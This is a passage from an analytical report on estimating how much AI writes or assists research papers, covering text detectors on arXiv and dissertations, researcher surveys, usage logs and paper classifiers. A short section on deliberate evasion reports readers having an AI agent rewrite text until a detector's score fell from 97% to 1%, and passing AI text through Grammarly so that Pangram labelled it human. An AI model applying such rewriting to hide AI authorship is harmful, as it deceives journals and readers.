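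The largest recent count across arXiv comes from a developer who posts as dopamine_daddy (2026) and who scored the full text of 12,750 papers from 2021 to July 2026. The detector flagged about 32% of the 2026 papers, with a peak of 39% in January. Before ChatGPT it had flagged 0.4%. According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, the developer said that it misses roughly 20% of AI-written papers, which makes its sensitivity about 80%. The corrected share for 2026 is therefore

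(32 − 0.4) / (80 − 0.4) = 39.7%.

The estimate depends far more on the detector's sensitivity than on its false-positive rate. If the true false-positive rate were 2%, the estimated share would fall only to 38%, but if the sensitivity were 60%, it would rise to 53%. The 80% sensitivity is the developer's own figure, and nobody has checked it independently. Readers of the announcement also criticised the study. One, who runs Pangram on arXiv papers for a website, reported much lower shares and noted that papers sometimes trigger a detector because they quote a chatbot's output as an example. Such quotations would most inflate the share in computer science, where the detector's figure reached 65%.

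### Why 0.7% says almost nothing about mathematics

In mathematics the same detector flagged only 0.7% of papers, which gives a corrected share of 0.4% if its sensitivity is 80%. The developer warned that the detector might not work properly on proofs, which consist largely of formulas and set phrases, so the low share is weak evidence that mathematicians rarely use AI to write. Nobody has published the detector's sensitivity on mathematics, so the values in the first column below are invented.

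| Assumed sensitivity on mathematics | Corrected share of AI-written papers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 1% | 50% |

The false-positive rate is just as uncertain. The 0.4% is an average over ten fields, each with only 200 papers from before ChatGPT. Even if the detector had flagged none of the 200 in mathematics, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. If it is 0.7%, the same as the flagged share, the corrected share is zero whatever the sensitivity. If the developer spread the sample evenly over fields and months, it has at most a few hundred mathematics papers from 2026, so 0.7% would be one or two papers.

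Authors' disclosures suggest that the detector misses a lot of AI use. Jin and colleagues found that between 3% and 9% of mathematics papers each month from March to July disclosed AI help with language or formatting. If 5% of papers had AI wording and the detector caught 80% of them, it would have flagged about 4.4%. Either it catches few mathematics papers with AI wording, or most of the help was too light to detect.

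### A detector built for mathematical text

In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) measured how well detectors work on mathematics and then trained better ones. They took proofs and ordinary paragraphs from arXiv papers posted between 2019 and 2021 and never revised. For each passage, they gave one of 15 language models the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing passage in the style of the original. This produced about 47,000 pairs of human and AI proofs and 45,000 pairs of paragraphs. Both passages in a pair cover the same subject at the same place in the same paper, so a detector cannot succeed merely by learning which topics are recent.

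Huang and colleagues prepared every passage in three forms: the LaTeX source, the text a program extracts from the PDF, and an image of the typeset page. They trained one detector for each form, starting from an open-weight language model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Extraction scrambles formulas, so a detector that reads the extracted text loses much of its evidence. SnapJudge, the detector that reads images, is the most useful in practice because readers seldom have the LaTeX source.

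The table shows the share of AI-written passages that each detector caught, averaged over five leading commercial models. The thresholds allow one false alarm in 1,000 human-written passages, except in the first row, which uses Pangram's own labels.

| Detector | Input | Proofs | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4, own labels | Extracted text | 32.4% | 69.4% |
| Pangram 4, reset threshold | Extracted text | 65.6% | 87.1% |
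| Huang and colleagues' text detector | Extracted text | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| SnapJudge | Page image | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' LaTeX detector | LaTeX source | 93.8% | 95.7% |

Pangram misses about two in three AI-written proofs. Its makers report that it catches more than 99% of AI text, but their tests exclude mathematics. When Huang and colleagues tightened the limit on false alarms to one in 100,000, SnapJudge still caught about two-thirds of the proofs.

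The detectors respond to how a proof is written rather than whether it is correct. Huang and colleagues tested this because AI proofs might contain more mistakes, which could have made them easier to detect. They had GPT-5.6 Sol judge 1,100 pairs of proofs. The detectors still caught most of the AI proofs that the model judged correct, and none of them flagged the human proofs that it judged wrong.

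Huang and colleagues then applied the LaTeX detector, not SnapJudge itself, to arXiv papers from 2018 to 2026. They took one random proof and one random paragraph from each sampled paper and allowed one false alarm in 10,000. In mathematics, the flagged share was close to zero before 2023 and had reached 17.6% of proofs and 23.1% of paragraphs by August 2026. The detector flagged 0.008% of proofs from before ChatGPT.

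False positives can't explain numbers of that size, so the correction depends almost entirely on sensitivity. At this threshold the LaTeX detector caught about 85% of the proofs and 92% of the paragraphs by the five commercial models, which puts the true August shares at about 21% for proofs and 25% for paragraphs. Both may be higher, since authors in August could use newer models than the ones in the test. When Huang and colleagues trained a smaller version of the detector without one of the models and tested it on that model, its detection rate for proofs was 11 percentage points lower. The same loss would raise the estimate for proofs to about 24%.

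These figures are shares of passages, so the share of papers depends on how AI use is spread among them. If AI wrote all the proofs in some papers and none in the others, about 21% of papers would have AI-written proofs. If it wrote half the proofs in each paper that used it, the share would be 42%. By the same reasoning for paragraphs, between 25% and 50% of papers would have AI wording.

In August, 24.1% of mathematics papers disclosed some AI use. If a quarter of papers had AI wording, nearly all of those could have disclosed it, but if half did, at most about half of those disclosed it. The second case is close to the earlier scenario in which 48% of August's papers involved AI and half of those disclosed it. However, the two studies cover different papers, since Huang and colleagues sampled only those with formal proofs.

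Disclosure of using AI to construct proofs was much lower, at 9.9%. The gap between that and the 21% figure for proofs doesn't necessarily mean that anyone concealed AI use, because an author who finds a proof and has AI write it up has not used AI to construct it.

### Polishing or writing

The flagged share also depends on how much AI help makes a text count as AI-written. Huang and colleagues' detectors flagged between 17% and 42% of peer reviews that people had written and AI had only polished, even with a very strict limit on false alarms. The researchers therefore trained more detectors to distinguish human-written, AI-polished and AI-generated text.

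Huang and colleagues expected to find a lot of polishing on arXiv. Instead, these detectors classified at most 1.1% of excerpts from recent papers as polished in any month, but up to 31.1% as generated. Huang and colleagues conclude that people now commonly use AI for more than polishing. The result is suggestive, but their examples of polishing all came from a single instruction to improve a passage's fluency and clarity. An author who makes five such requests in a row may end up with text that looks generated, even though every idea in it was there at the start.

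An earlier study, *GPT Editors, Not Authors* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It looked for abrupt changes of style in arXiv papers, which would appear if an author had pasted AI-written sections among their own. Papers with more AI-like wording did not have more of these changes, which the study interprets as a sign that authors use AI to edit evenly throughout a paper. But a paper that AI wrote entirely would be just as uniform. The two studies also cover different periods, and authors may have moved from editing to drafting with AI as the models improved.

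### Doctoral dissertations

Dissertations are a useful comparison because every doctoral student writes one and each has a single author. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, studied nearly all graduates of American STEM doctoral programmes since 2019. They found no AI writing before 2023 but found it in 29% of the dissertations from 2026. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

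*使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Nature*, describes a study that ran Pangram on the abstracts of more than 226,000 dissertations. Pangram flagged 1.7% of abstracts for AI use in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% from January to May 2026. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, which the study combines, at 36%. Pangram classified 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated.

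Abstracts are mostly ordinary prose, so Pangram's weakness with proofs matters less here. Still, if it missed the same share of abstracts as it did of paragraphs in the test by Huang and colleagues (about 31%), the true share in 2026 would be about 42%. That is probably too high for most fields, because the test used passages from papers full of mathematics.

Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed AI use. By the formula D = U × r, at most about one in six of the students who used AI to write said so. The share could be lower, because counting students whose AI use left no trace in the abstract would raise U and so reduce r. Disclosure was clearly more common in mathematics preprints, where at least 24% of authors who used AI in August disclosed it. Students may have less reason to disclose, since Gross and colleagues found few universities whose AI policies explicitly cover dissertation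 research.

Gross and colleagues also linked the graduates to their later jobs. Among those with a first degree from the United States, graduates with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely than others from the same programme and year to go into academic research, and 16% more likely to go into industry. They do not claim that AI caused the difference. Gross suggests that students who already planned to leave academia may have relied on AI more because their future employers would not judge them by the dissertation.

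For the forecast, the speed of the change matters more than the students' careers. They will make up a large part of the active researchers of 2029, and many already write with AI. But a student who handed in a dissertation in May 2026 did most of the research before agents became reliable in late 2025, so the abstract is almost no evidence of whether the student used AI in that research.

### How the measurements drift

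All of these methods compare new papers with fixed estimates of how humans and AI write, but both change. In the "pivotal" example, suppose that the true AI share stays at 20% but newer models use the word in only 6% of their sentences. The word then appears in 2.8% of all sentences, and anyone still using the old figure of 12% would estimate that the AI share had fallen to 8%. Something like this happened with "delve", the best-known sign of ChatGPT's writing, which newer models use much less.

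The estimate can also be too high if people pick up the style of the AI text they read. If people began to use "pivotal" in 3% of their own sentences while the models still used it in 12%, the same calculation would give 28% instead of 20%. One reader of the study of 12,750 papers therefore objected that papers from before ChatGPT are a poor control for papers from 2026. Nobody has a large collection of recent papers known to be free of AI, so the false-positive rate on current human writing is unknown.

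Switching detector versions can create a false trend. In the test by Huang and colleagues, Pangram's version 3.3.2 detected 13.4% of the AI-written proofs from their LaTeX source, and version 4 detected 36.3%. Researchers who switched versions between two years would see the flagged share of proofs almost triple even if mathematicians' use of AI had not changed. A time series should use one version for all years, and a resolution criterion that relies on a detector should name the version.

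The detector may also have memorized its control papers. *The rising tide pt1* (2026), a blog post about running a detector on arXiv abstracts, gives an extreme example. A detector that answered "human" for every abstract it saw in training and guessed at random on the rest would flag nothing from 2022 and half of everything from 2026, whoever wrote the abstracts. The post rejects this explanation for the observed rise because such a detector's rate would jump to its final level as soon as its training papers ended, whereas Pangram's figures for computer science climbed over several years. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem in their own work, because the model they started from had probably been trained on many of the human-written papers.

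Authors can also avoid detection deliberately. In the discussion of dopamine_daddy's study, one reader had an AI agent rewrite an AI-generated article until its detection score fell from 97% to 1%. Another passed AI-written text through the writing assistant Grammarly and found that Pangram then classified all of it as human. These are single, unchecked reports, but they suggest that the share of text flagged as AI-written will fall behind actual use if journals begin to punish authors based on a detector's results. People cannot reliably identify AI-written text either. United Nations University's *Adoption and Detection Overview* describes a 2023 study in which readers failed to recognise a third of the medical abstracts that ChatGPT had written.

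### Writers whose first language is not English

The same United Nations University overview warns that automatic detectors can be biased against people who write in English as a second language. Someone with a smaller vocabulary and a stock of learned phrases may write more predictably, and some early detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI. A country or university with many such writers would then appear to use more AI than it does.

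Non-native writers also have more reason to use AI, so a higher flagged share does not show bias by itself. Gross and colleagues found AI writing more often among students from non-English-speaking countries, and He and Bu's estimates from journal articles grew fastest in such countries. Checking the detector on text from before chatbots existed helps separate bias from use. American doctoral programmes already had many foreign students in 2019, yet Pangram flagged essentially no dissertations from before 2023. The difference in 2026 is therefore unlikely to come from how these students write without AI, although they may since have learned some of their English from chatbots.

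A detector accurate enough to estimate AI use across a field can still be wrong about an individual paper. arXiv received 8,203 mathematics papers in September. If all of them were human-written, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.4% would wrongly flag about 33. Those errors would hardly affect an estimate for the whole field, but 33 sets of authors could lose their reputations if a journal took the flags as proof.

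### Who wrote the words and who did the research

Huang and colleagues' account of their own work shows how little a paper's wording can reveal about AI's part in the research. They proposed the research questions and designed the experiments, though some ideas came out of discussions with AI. Several Claude models helped write the code, schedule the training and compute the results. The researchers drafted most of the main text themselves, had AI polish it, and revised it again. They wrote some passages in Chinese and had AI translate them, while AI drafted most of the appendix. A detector would probably flag the translated passages, even though the thinking in them was human, and would miss AI's contribution to the code and the discussions.

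The opposite case matters most for mathematics. If a mathematician gets the key step of a proof from a chatbot and writes it up by hand, a detector will find nothing. In a subfield where people work this way, AI could contribute to most new theorems while the flagged share stayed low. In another, every paper could contain AI-written paragraphs even though people found all the arguments without AI. Proofs are better evidence than abstracts, since an author who asks AI for a proof may well paste in its answer, but a detector still cannot tell whether AI found the proof or only wrote it up.

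A survey could connect the two. Suppose a panel takes 100 papers that a detector flagged and 100 that it did not, asks all the authors what AI contributed, and hears of central use from 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. If the detector flags 25% of all papers, the share with central use is

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

The detector would then have classified half of the papers with central use as human-written. The panel would need to repeat the survey with each new generation of models, because both the 60% and the 20% could change as authors move from asking AI for wording to asking it for proofs.

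## Asking researchers and reading usage records

Researchers know what part AI played in their work, which a detector can only estimate. Yet surveys of researchers from the first half of 2026 have headline figures as different as 20% and 84%, partly because the organisers asked different people different questions.

### Who answered the main surveys

In June 2024 the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two German research organisations, invited all their employees to take a survey about AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), the 6,215 researchers who completed it were broadly representative of the two organisations. The survey covered AI tools of every kind and predates today's agents, so its results are now useful mainly as a baseline.

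More recent surveys have relied on volunteers. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports answers from 1,260 quantitative social scientists. *2026 AI Survey Results* (2026) covers policy researchers reached through the channels of APPAM, an American association for public policy research. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, of the mathematics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed mathematics graduate students and postdocs, most of them in the United States, for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). They call the survey "an informal temperature check" and not a rigorous data collection.

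| Survey | Date | Who answered | How the organisers reached them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Society | June 2024 | 6,215 researchers | Invitation to all staff |
| Anthropic | February–March 2026 | 1,260 social scientists | Emails about a study offering a paid Claude subscription |
| APPAM | April–May 2026 | 322 policy researchers | Newsletter, email and social media |
| Brandenberger and colleagues | September–October 2026 | 268 early-career mathematicians | Colleagues, mailing lists and group chats |

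Publishers also survey researchers about their use of AI. Elsevier reported that 58% used it in 2025, and Springer Nature has reported 69%. The difference would measure growth only if both publishers had asked the same kind of researcher the same question.

### How the wording changes the answer

In APPAM's survey, 84% of respondents had used a general-purpose AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past 12 months. About 65% used AI tools at least once a week, and 33% used them daily or almost daily. In the German survey, 77.8% used AI for work at least occasionally, but only 25.9% used it every day.

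The share of researchers who report using AI depends on the period a survey asks about, even if they all use it equally often. Suppose every researcher in a field uses AI 12 times a year, at random moments. A survey would find that 100% had used it in the past year, about 60% in the past four weeks and about 21% in the past week.

Anthropic's two main figures cover different tools as well as different periods. The first is the 81% who answered yes to "Have you previously used genAI models to aid your research process?" The second is the 20% who said they regularly (more than once a week) used an AI coding assistant built into their command line, the text window where programmers type instructions, and confirmed it by naming such a tool.

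An economist who asks ChatGPT about her regressions every morning counts in the 81% but not in the 20%. So does a sociologist who runs agents every day in a desktop app, because the question behind the 20% covered only command-line tools. The 61-point gap therefore reflects differences in frequency, type of tool and interface. The repetition condition for a standard tool requires use in most weeks, and neither figure shows how many social scientists use AI of any kind that often.

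### Who chooses to answer

Like the computer algebra users in the Canadian survey, people who use AI are probably more willing to answer. If they are k times as likely to answer as non-users, and the true share of users is p, the survey will report

o = k·p / (k·p + 1 − p).

Solving for the true share gives

p = o / (o + k(1 − o)).

The table applies this to the surveys of 2026.

| Reported share | True share if users are twice as likely to answer | True share if three times as likely |
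|---|---|---|
| 84% (APPAM, past 12 months) | 72% | 64% |
| 81% (Anthropic, ever used) | 68% | 59% |
| 65% (APPAM, at least weekly) | 48% | 38% |
| 20% (Anthropic, coding agents) | 11% | 8% |

At either ratio, self-selection would leave "ever used" at or above one half but would bring weekly use, which matters more for the forecast, below it. The value of k is unknown for all these surveys. Anthropic expects that its respondents use AI more, and are more optimistic about it, than the people who did not reply. The respondents resembled an earlier sample that received a more general invitation, which suggests that the offer of a subscription added little bias. The comparison doesn't show how either group differed from the people who ignored both invitations.

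The way a survey recruits respondents can skew its sample towards AI enthusiasts. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 mathematics students and researchers, who described how they used AI in late 2025. The team found them mainly through mailing lists and X. *Survey on AI Tools in Mathematics* (Li, 2025), a post in a chat channel about machine learning for theorem proving, appears to be an invitation to the same survey. It offered gift cards to three respondents drawn at random. Mathematicians with no interest in machine learning are unlikely to read that channel. Even so, four of the 27 respondents who gave a usable answer about their preferences never wanted to use AI.

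Organisers can correct some imbalances by weighting replies. If a department has 6% of the population but only 3% of the replies, counting each of its replies twice roughly restores its share. In a November 2025 campus survey by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), mathematics was under-represented among the graduate students and postdocs who replied, and the newspaper did not adjust for this. Weighting by department does not help if AI users are more likely to answer than non-users in the same department, because the organisers don't know how many users each department has.

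### What the mathematicians answered

Of the 268 early-career mathematicians, 227 (85%) named at least one task for which they used AI. Brandenberger and colleagues report that most of the others used it minimally, so the share with any use is higher. Paying out of pocket is a better sign of regular use, because few graduate students would keep paying for something they rarely open. Of the 181 who answered a question about subscriptions, about 112 (62%) paid at least part of the cost themselves, which is 42% of all respondents.

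Young researchers' use of AI is a poor guide to use across a whole profession. In Anthropic's survey, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents every week, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. The German survey also found more frequent use among younger researchers. The share among all mathematicians is therefore probably below 85%.

The survey of mathematicians gives a less clear picture than the others of whether self-selection raised or lowered the share of AI users. Its questionnaire dealt at length with career worries, and 69.9% of respondents said they had become less likely over the previous months to stay in academic mathematics. It may have attracted people who dislike AI as strongly as it attracted heavy users. If non-users were twice as likely as users to answer, the true share of early-career mathematicians using AI would be 92%.

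Many of the users do not enjoy it. In the survey, 54.8% said they did not like using AI for research, according to the Indian news report *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* (Aaj Tak, 2026). One respondent would prefer never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with those who did, and would follow stricter norms if the field agreed on them. Another wrote that their adviser expected heavy use. Reluctant users like these could stop quickly if journals or departments changed the rules, but competition could equally keep them using AI for years.

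Survey respondents can misreport which tools they use. Besides running their survey, Collins and colleagues recorded seven people translating proofs into Lean, with AI tools allowed for half of the problems. When the participants later listed the tools they had used, some left tools out. Such omissions lower reported use, while self-selection usually raises it, and nobody knows how far the two cancel out.

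### What usage records add

AI companies record what their customers do, so their data do not depend on people's memory or on who responds to a survey. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed the records of OpenAI's Codex up to June 2026. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. Four of the six authors work for OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors.

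The records show how unequal use can be. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT over 28 days, counting users and tokens (the words and parts of words a model writes).

| Accounts | Users who used Codex | Tokens written by Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

By these figures, Codex wrote at least 20 times as much text per individual user as ChatGPT did. Reported figures for engineers' AI use can also differ depending on the method of averaging. On organisational accounts, Codex wrote 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all the tokens that engineers received, because a minority used it very heavily.

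Records also show what people delegate. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request, in a 0.1% sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data. By these estimates, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This would be hard to collect in a survey, since few people could say how long a task would have taken them without help.

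But company records leave out non-users. The 17.3% is a share of people already active on ChatGPT or Codex. The records of several companies also can't be added together. If 40% of a department uses ChatGPT and 30% uses Claude, the share using at least one of them could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many people use both.

Academic fields are also hard to identify from usage records. To track growth, Johnston and colleagues sorted users into developers, general knowledge workers and personal users. A mathematician who asks for a numerical experiment would probably count as a developer. Because the records are private, outsiders cannot repeat the analysis as they can a count of arXiv papers.

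### Counting agents in public code

Some usage records are public. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is listed by default as co-author of the changes, called commits, that it makes to a program, and anyone can see these if the program is public on GitHub. Yang (2026), in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, linked GitHub accounts to ORCID, a register that gives each researcher a permanent identifier. He identified 15,933 scientists with active accounts and recent peer-reviewed papers, of whom 331 (2.1%) had made commits with Claude Code by February 2026.

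The share was highest among economists and social scientists, at up to 3.4%, and lowest among mathematicians and environmental scientists, at about 1.4%. Each field had few users, so these figures are imprecise. If 1,000 of the scientists were mathematicians, 1.4% would be 14 people, and the 95% margin of error would be about 0.7 points.

Yang's count and Anthropic's survey were taken at almost the same time but gave very different results. In the survey, 20% of social scientists used coding agents every week, and 86% of those used Claude Code, which makes about 17% of all respondents. Yang's highest figure for any field was a fifth of that. The survey's share is probably too high because its respondents volunteered for a study about AI, while Yang's count misses anyone who keeps code private, uses another company's agent, removes the co-author line or does not use GitHub.

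The same gaps may have produced the ranking of fields. Suppose 17% of both economists and mathematicians used Claude Code, but it left a public trace for 20% of the economists who used it and 8% of the mathematicians who did. The count would then show 3.4% for economists and 1.4% for mathematicians, almost exactly what Yang found.

### Why mathematics ranks low in adoption and high in output

Mathematics came last in Yang's ranking but had the largest excess of preprints. Contaldi, who calls the ranking a survey, inferred from this that the tools' ability matters more than their adoption. That may be true, but the ranking is too weak to support it.

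Simple arithmetic shows that 1.4% cannot be the adoption rate behind the surge. If a share u of mathematicians uses AI, and each of them writes m times as many papers as before, output rises by a fraction

u × (m − 1).

In September, mathematics preprints were about 94% above their earlier trend. If the 1.4% of mathematicians Yang counted as AI users had caused the whole increase, each would have needed to write about 68 times as many papers as before. Contaldi found that no name appeared on more than 12 mathematics papers that month. If half of all mathematicians used AI, each user would need to write 2.9 times as many papers as before, and if 85% did, 2.1 times as many. Either AI caused only a small part of the increase, or far more mathematicians used it than Yang counted.

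Mathematicians may not need Claude Code, the tool this count measures. They can work on a proof in an ordinary chat window, which leaves no commit. The count also leaves out OpenAI's systems, which authors in Jin and colleagues' sample named far more often than Anthropic's. *Claude Code for the Working Mathematician*, a guide on the University of Oregon's website, recommends Claude Code for tasks that almost all mathematicians have, but its author had not found it useful for proving theorems.

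The sources also cover different dates. Yang's data end in February 2026, a month before the break in the number of mathematics papers and seven months before the record count in September. He expected about 10% of the scientists to use Claude Code by the end of the year if growth continued at the same rate. One of the early-career mathematicians wrote that AI had come to their attention only around July. Adoption in mathematics may have been low in February and high by the summer, in which case the sources do not conflict.

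Finally, the same amount of AI use may produce more papers in some fields than in others. A proof can be most of a mathematics paper, whereas an economist who gets her code written faster still has to obtain data and justify the study's design. In Anthropic's survey, social scientists who used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, but had not submitted more papers to journals. Early adopters may already have been more productive. Anthropic is running an experiment that gives randomly selected researchers access to Claude Code, which should show whether the tool itself increases social scientists' output.

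The wrong tool and the early date are the best supported of these explanations. They would explain most of the mismatch without assuming anything special about mathematics. Testing Contaldi's explanation properly would require data on all kinds of AI use, by field, for the months that the paper counts cover.

### A survey that would settle the question

Volunteers cannot settle the specimen question for mathematics, so the panel should write individually to everyone who wrote or co-wrote one of the 500 papers in its random sample. It should question every coauthor because one may not know what another asked a chatbot. The invitation should present a study of how mathematicians prepare papers and also ask about colleagues, computer algebra and libraries, so that people who never use AI have as much reason to reply as those who do.

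One of the early-career mathematicians found it hard to say whether an idea came from AI or occurred to them while discussing the problem with it. Questions about specific events are easier to answer than a question about AI's "contribution":

> 1. Did you ask an AI system to prove, disprove or check any statement in this paper?
> 2. Does the paper contain a mathematical step that first appeared in an AI system's answer, even if you rewrote it?
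> 3. Did an AI system suggest the problem, or a change to it that you adopted?
> 4. Did an AI system write any part of a formal proof of the paper's results?
> 5. In how many of the past four weeks did you use an AI system for research?

A paper would count if any author answered yes to question 2, 3 or 4. Question 1 identifies authors who tried AI without success. The panel should write to the authors within a month after each paper appears, while they still remember.

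Question 5 measures repeated use, but a random sample of papers over-represents people who write many papers. The panel can correct this by weighting each person's answer by one divided by their number of papers. In the earlier example, where AI users write five papers a year and others write one, each user's answer gets a weight of one fifth, which lowers the estimate from 56% to the correct 20%.

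Missing replies remain the main difficulty, as they were for De Bie. If a share q of the sampled papers gets a reply, and a share y of those count, the true share in the sample lies between q·y and q·y + 1 − q. To guarantee a "yes" whatever the missing replies would have been, q·y must be at least 54.4%, the specimen's threshold. If 70% of the answered papers count, the panel needs replies for 78% of the sample, a rate few surveys of busy people reach.

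A cheaper method is to pursue a random part of the silent group. Suppose that the authors of 300 papers reply and 70% of these papers count. The panel then picks 50 of the other 200 papers at random and keeps trying, by telephone or through the authors' departments, until it has an answer for each. If 40% of those count, the estimate for all papers is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%,

with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the whole interval lies above one half. The resolution criterion would have to accept this estimate in advance, in place of its rule that silence means no use.

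The panel should also check the answers against records. It could ask 50 respondents to download their chat histories and run a program that reports only the weeks in which they used AI for research. If a quarter of those who reported no use had in fact used it, the panel would know roughly how much to raise its estimate of repeated use. It should ask respondents to agree to this only after they have answered the questionnaire, because people who expect a check may answer differently.

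## Measuring AI as a research method across the natural sciences

Published papers in the laboratory sciences reveal much of the AI use in those fields, because a paper normally describes how its authors produced and analysed their data. Several research groups have searched databases of millions of papers for this use. Their estimates range from under 1% of papers to nearly 9%. The studies cover different fields and years, and they apply different criteria for deciding whether a paper uses AI.

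### Searching for AI terms

The crudest measure is a count of papers that contain a particular phrase. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) counted articles in the Nature family of journals that contain "artificial intelligence". The number rose more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. In *Nature* itself it rose fourteenfold, from about 50 to more than 700. The publisher launched many journals in that decade, which raises the count for the whole family even if the share of AI papers in each journal stays the same.

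Duede and colleagues built their list of terms more carefully, starting with a few obvious ones such as "deep neural network". They trained a program on arXiv papers about AI to find, for each term, the ten others that appear in the most similar contexts. AI experts at three institutions then added missing terms and struck out ambiguous ones, such as "convolutional", which has a separate mathematical meaning, and "ML", which can stand for millilitre. The team went through this cycle three times.

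Measured with this list, the share of papers engaging with AI rose by 1,293% between 1985 and 2022, to nearly 9%. Duede and colleagues call this a thirteenfold increase, although the final share is almost 14 times the first. Almost all of the rise came before ChatGPT, so it reflects the spread of earlier machine learning. The researchers acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish papers that use AI from papers that develop it or only discuss it.

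### Training a classifier on examples

A classifier learns from examples which papers to count, so nobody has to choose search terms. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) applies one to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. The papers cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and come from OpenAlex, an open index of research.

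Hao and colleagues started from BERT, an older language model, and trained it in two stages. They first used 26,165 papers from eight AI journals and conferences as positive examples and 291,035 randomly chosen papers as negative ones. They then used the trained model to find other venues whose papers it overwhelmingly classified as AI papers, and trained it again on papers from those venues. One version used titles and another used abstracts, and they averaged the two scores.

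Twelve experts checked the result on 1,320 papers, with three experts reading each paper. They agreed almost perfectly with each other, and the classifier had an F1-score of 0.875 against their majority verdicts. The F1-score combines precision P, the share of flagged papers that are correct, with recall R, the share of true AI papers that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. That share is an average over 45 years, in most of which AI was rare, and it excludes computer science and mathematics because those fields develop AI methods. It therefore doesn't contradict the 9% that Duede and colleagues found for a single recent year across 20 fields. The classifier may also miss papers that use AI only in passing, since it was trained on papers mainly about AI.

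### Asking a language model what the authors did

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) tries to separate research that applies AI from research that only mentions it. The preprint covers 227.9 million articles, books, dissertations and preprints in 46 fields from 1960 to 2024, also from OpenAlex. A small open-weight language model first copied out, word for word, the sentences in each abstract that describe the study's methods. Then, given only those sentences, it listed the methods and classified whether any was an AI method. An essay on the ethics of AI in medicine should fail this test, because it has no sentences describing methods.

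They also searched the same abstracts for 60 AI terms. The gap between the two results estimates how many papers mention AI without applying it. Mentions exceeded applications throughout in the physical sciences and engineering, probably because many authors there develop AI methods without using them to answer a research question. Mentions were also persistently higher in the social sciences and humanities, where many authors discuss AI as a subject. The two measures were about equal until 2002 in the life sciences and until 2014 in the health sciences. Mentions have been consistently higher since then, so a search for terms now overstates the use of AI as a method in both fields.

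The gap is a rough estimate because the term list also produces errors. It lacks "artificial intelligence" and "ChatGPT" but includes "fine tuning", which physicists also use for theories whose constants must take implausibly exact values. The list and the model may also define AI differently, as may the studies. For example, principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901, is among the most common AI methods in the *Nature* study, while Castro-Torres and colleagues list it as ordinary statistics.

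Even people find it hard to judge whether a study's methods involve AI. Five coders read 911 abstracts, three to each abstract, and agreed in only 75.4% of cases. Against the final labels, the model had a precision of 85.8% and a recall of 97.9%. These figures favour the model, because the coders settled the final labels in a discussion where they reconsidered their answers in light of the model's. Against the coders' own agreed labels, the model's precision was 83.0% and its recall was 96.2%.

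The preprint reports that false negatives were seven times as common as false positives, and concludes that the study is unlikely to overstate AI adoption. It appears to have swapped the two error rates, because its precision and recall show the opposite. For every 100 abstracts the model flagged, about 14 were flagged wrongly, and the model missed only about two that it should have flagged.

The conclusion may still hold, because the sample contained about as many abstracts with AI methods as with other methods, whereas AI is much rarer in the full collection. If the model missed two AI papers in every 100 that it labelled as using other methods, those misses add up. In a field where it flags 5% of papers, the true share would be about

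0.858 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.2%.

The misses would then outnumber the wrong flags, and the study would understate AI adoption in that field by about a fifth. This estimate is rough because the 2% comes from only about six missed abstracts.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, further divide AI papers into four types. Foundational papers develop AI methods, adaptation papers modify a model for a problem in another field, tool papers apply an existing model, and discussion papers only refer to AI. They exclude discussion papers when counting adoption. Tool papers come closest to meeting the central-use condition for a standard tool. A forecast that also counts foundational papers will partly measure the growth of AI research itself.

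### Reading abstracts or full papers

Estimates of AI use can depend more on which part of a paper researchers analyze than on how they analyze it. Castro-Torres and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the methods sections of 347,522 articles from *PLOS ONE*, a journal that publishes in all sciences. They found AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but in only 2.1% of the same articles' abstracts. In the life sciences, the figures were 7.1% and 1.6%.

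They doubt that 7.6% applies to science as a whole, since *PLOS ONE* publishes mostly quantitative studies. They also did not measure how often the model wrongly flagged a full text. The comparison is still useful because dividing the abstract figure by the full-text figure gives the share of AI papers whose abstracts name the method.

| Period | AI methods in full text | AI methods in abstract | Abstracts that name the AI method |
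|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2019 | 5.6% | 1.1% | about 20% |
| 2020–2024 | 12.4% | 4.6% | about 37% |

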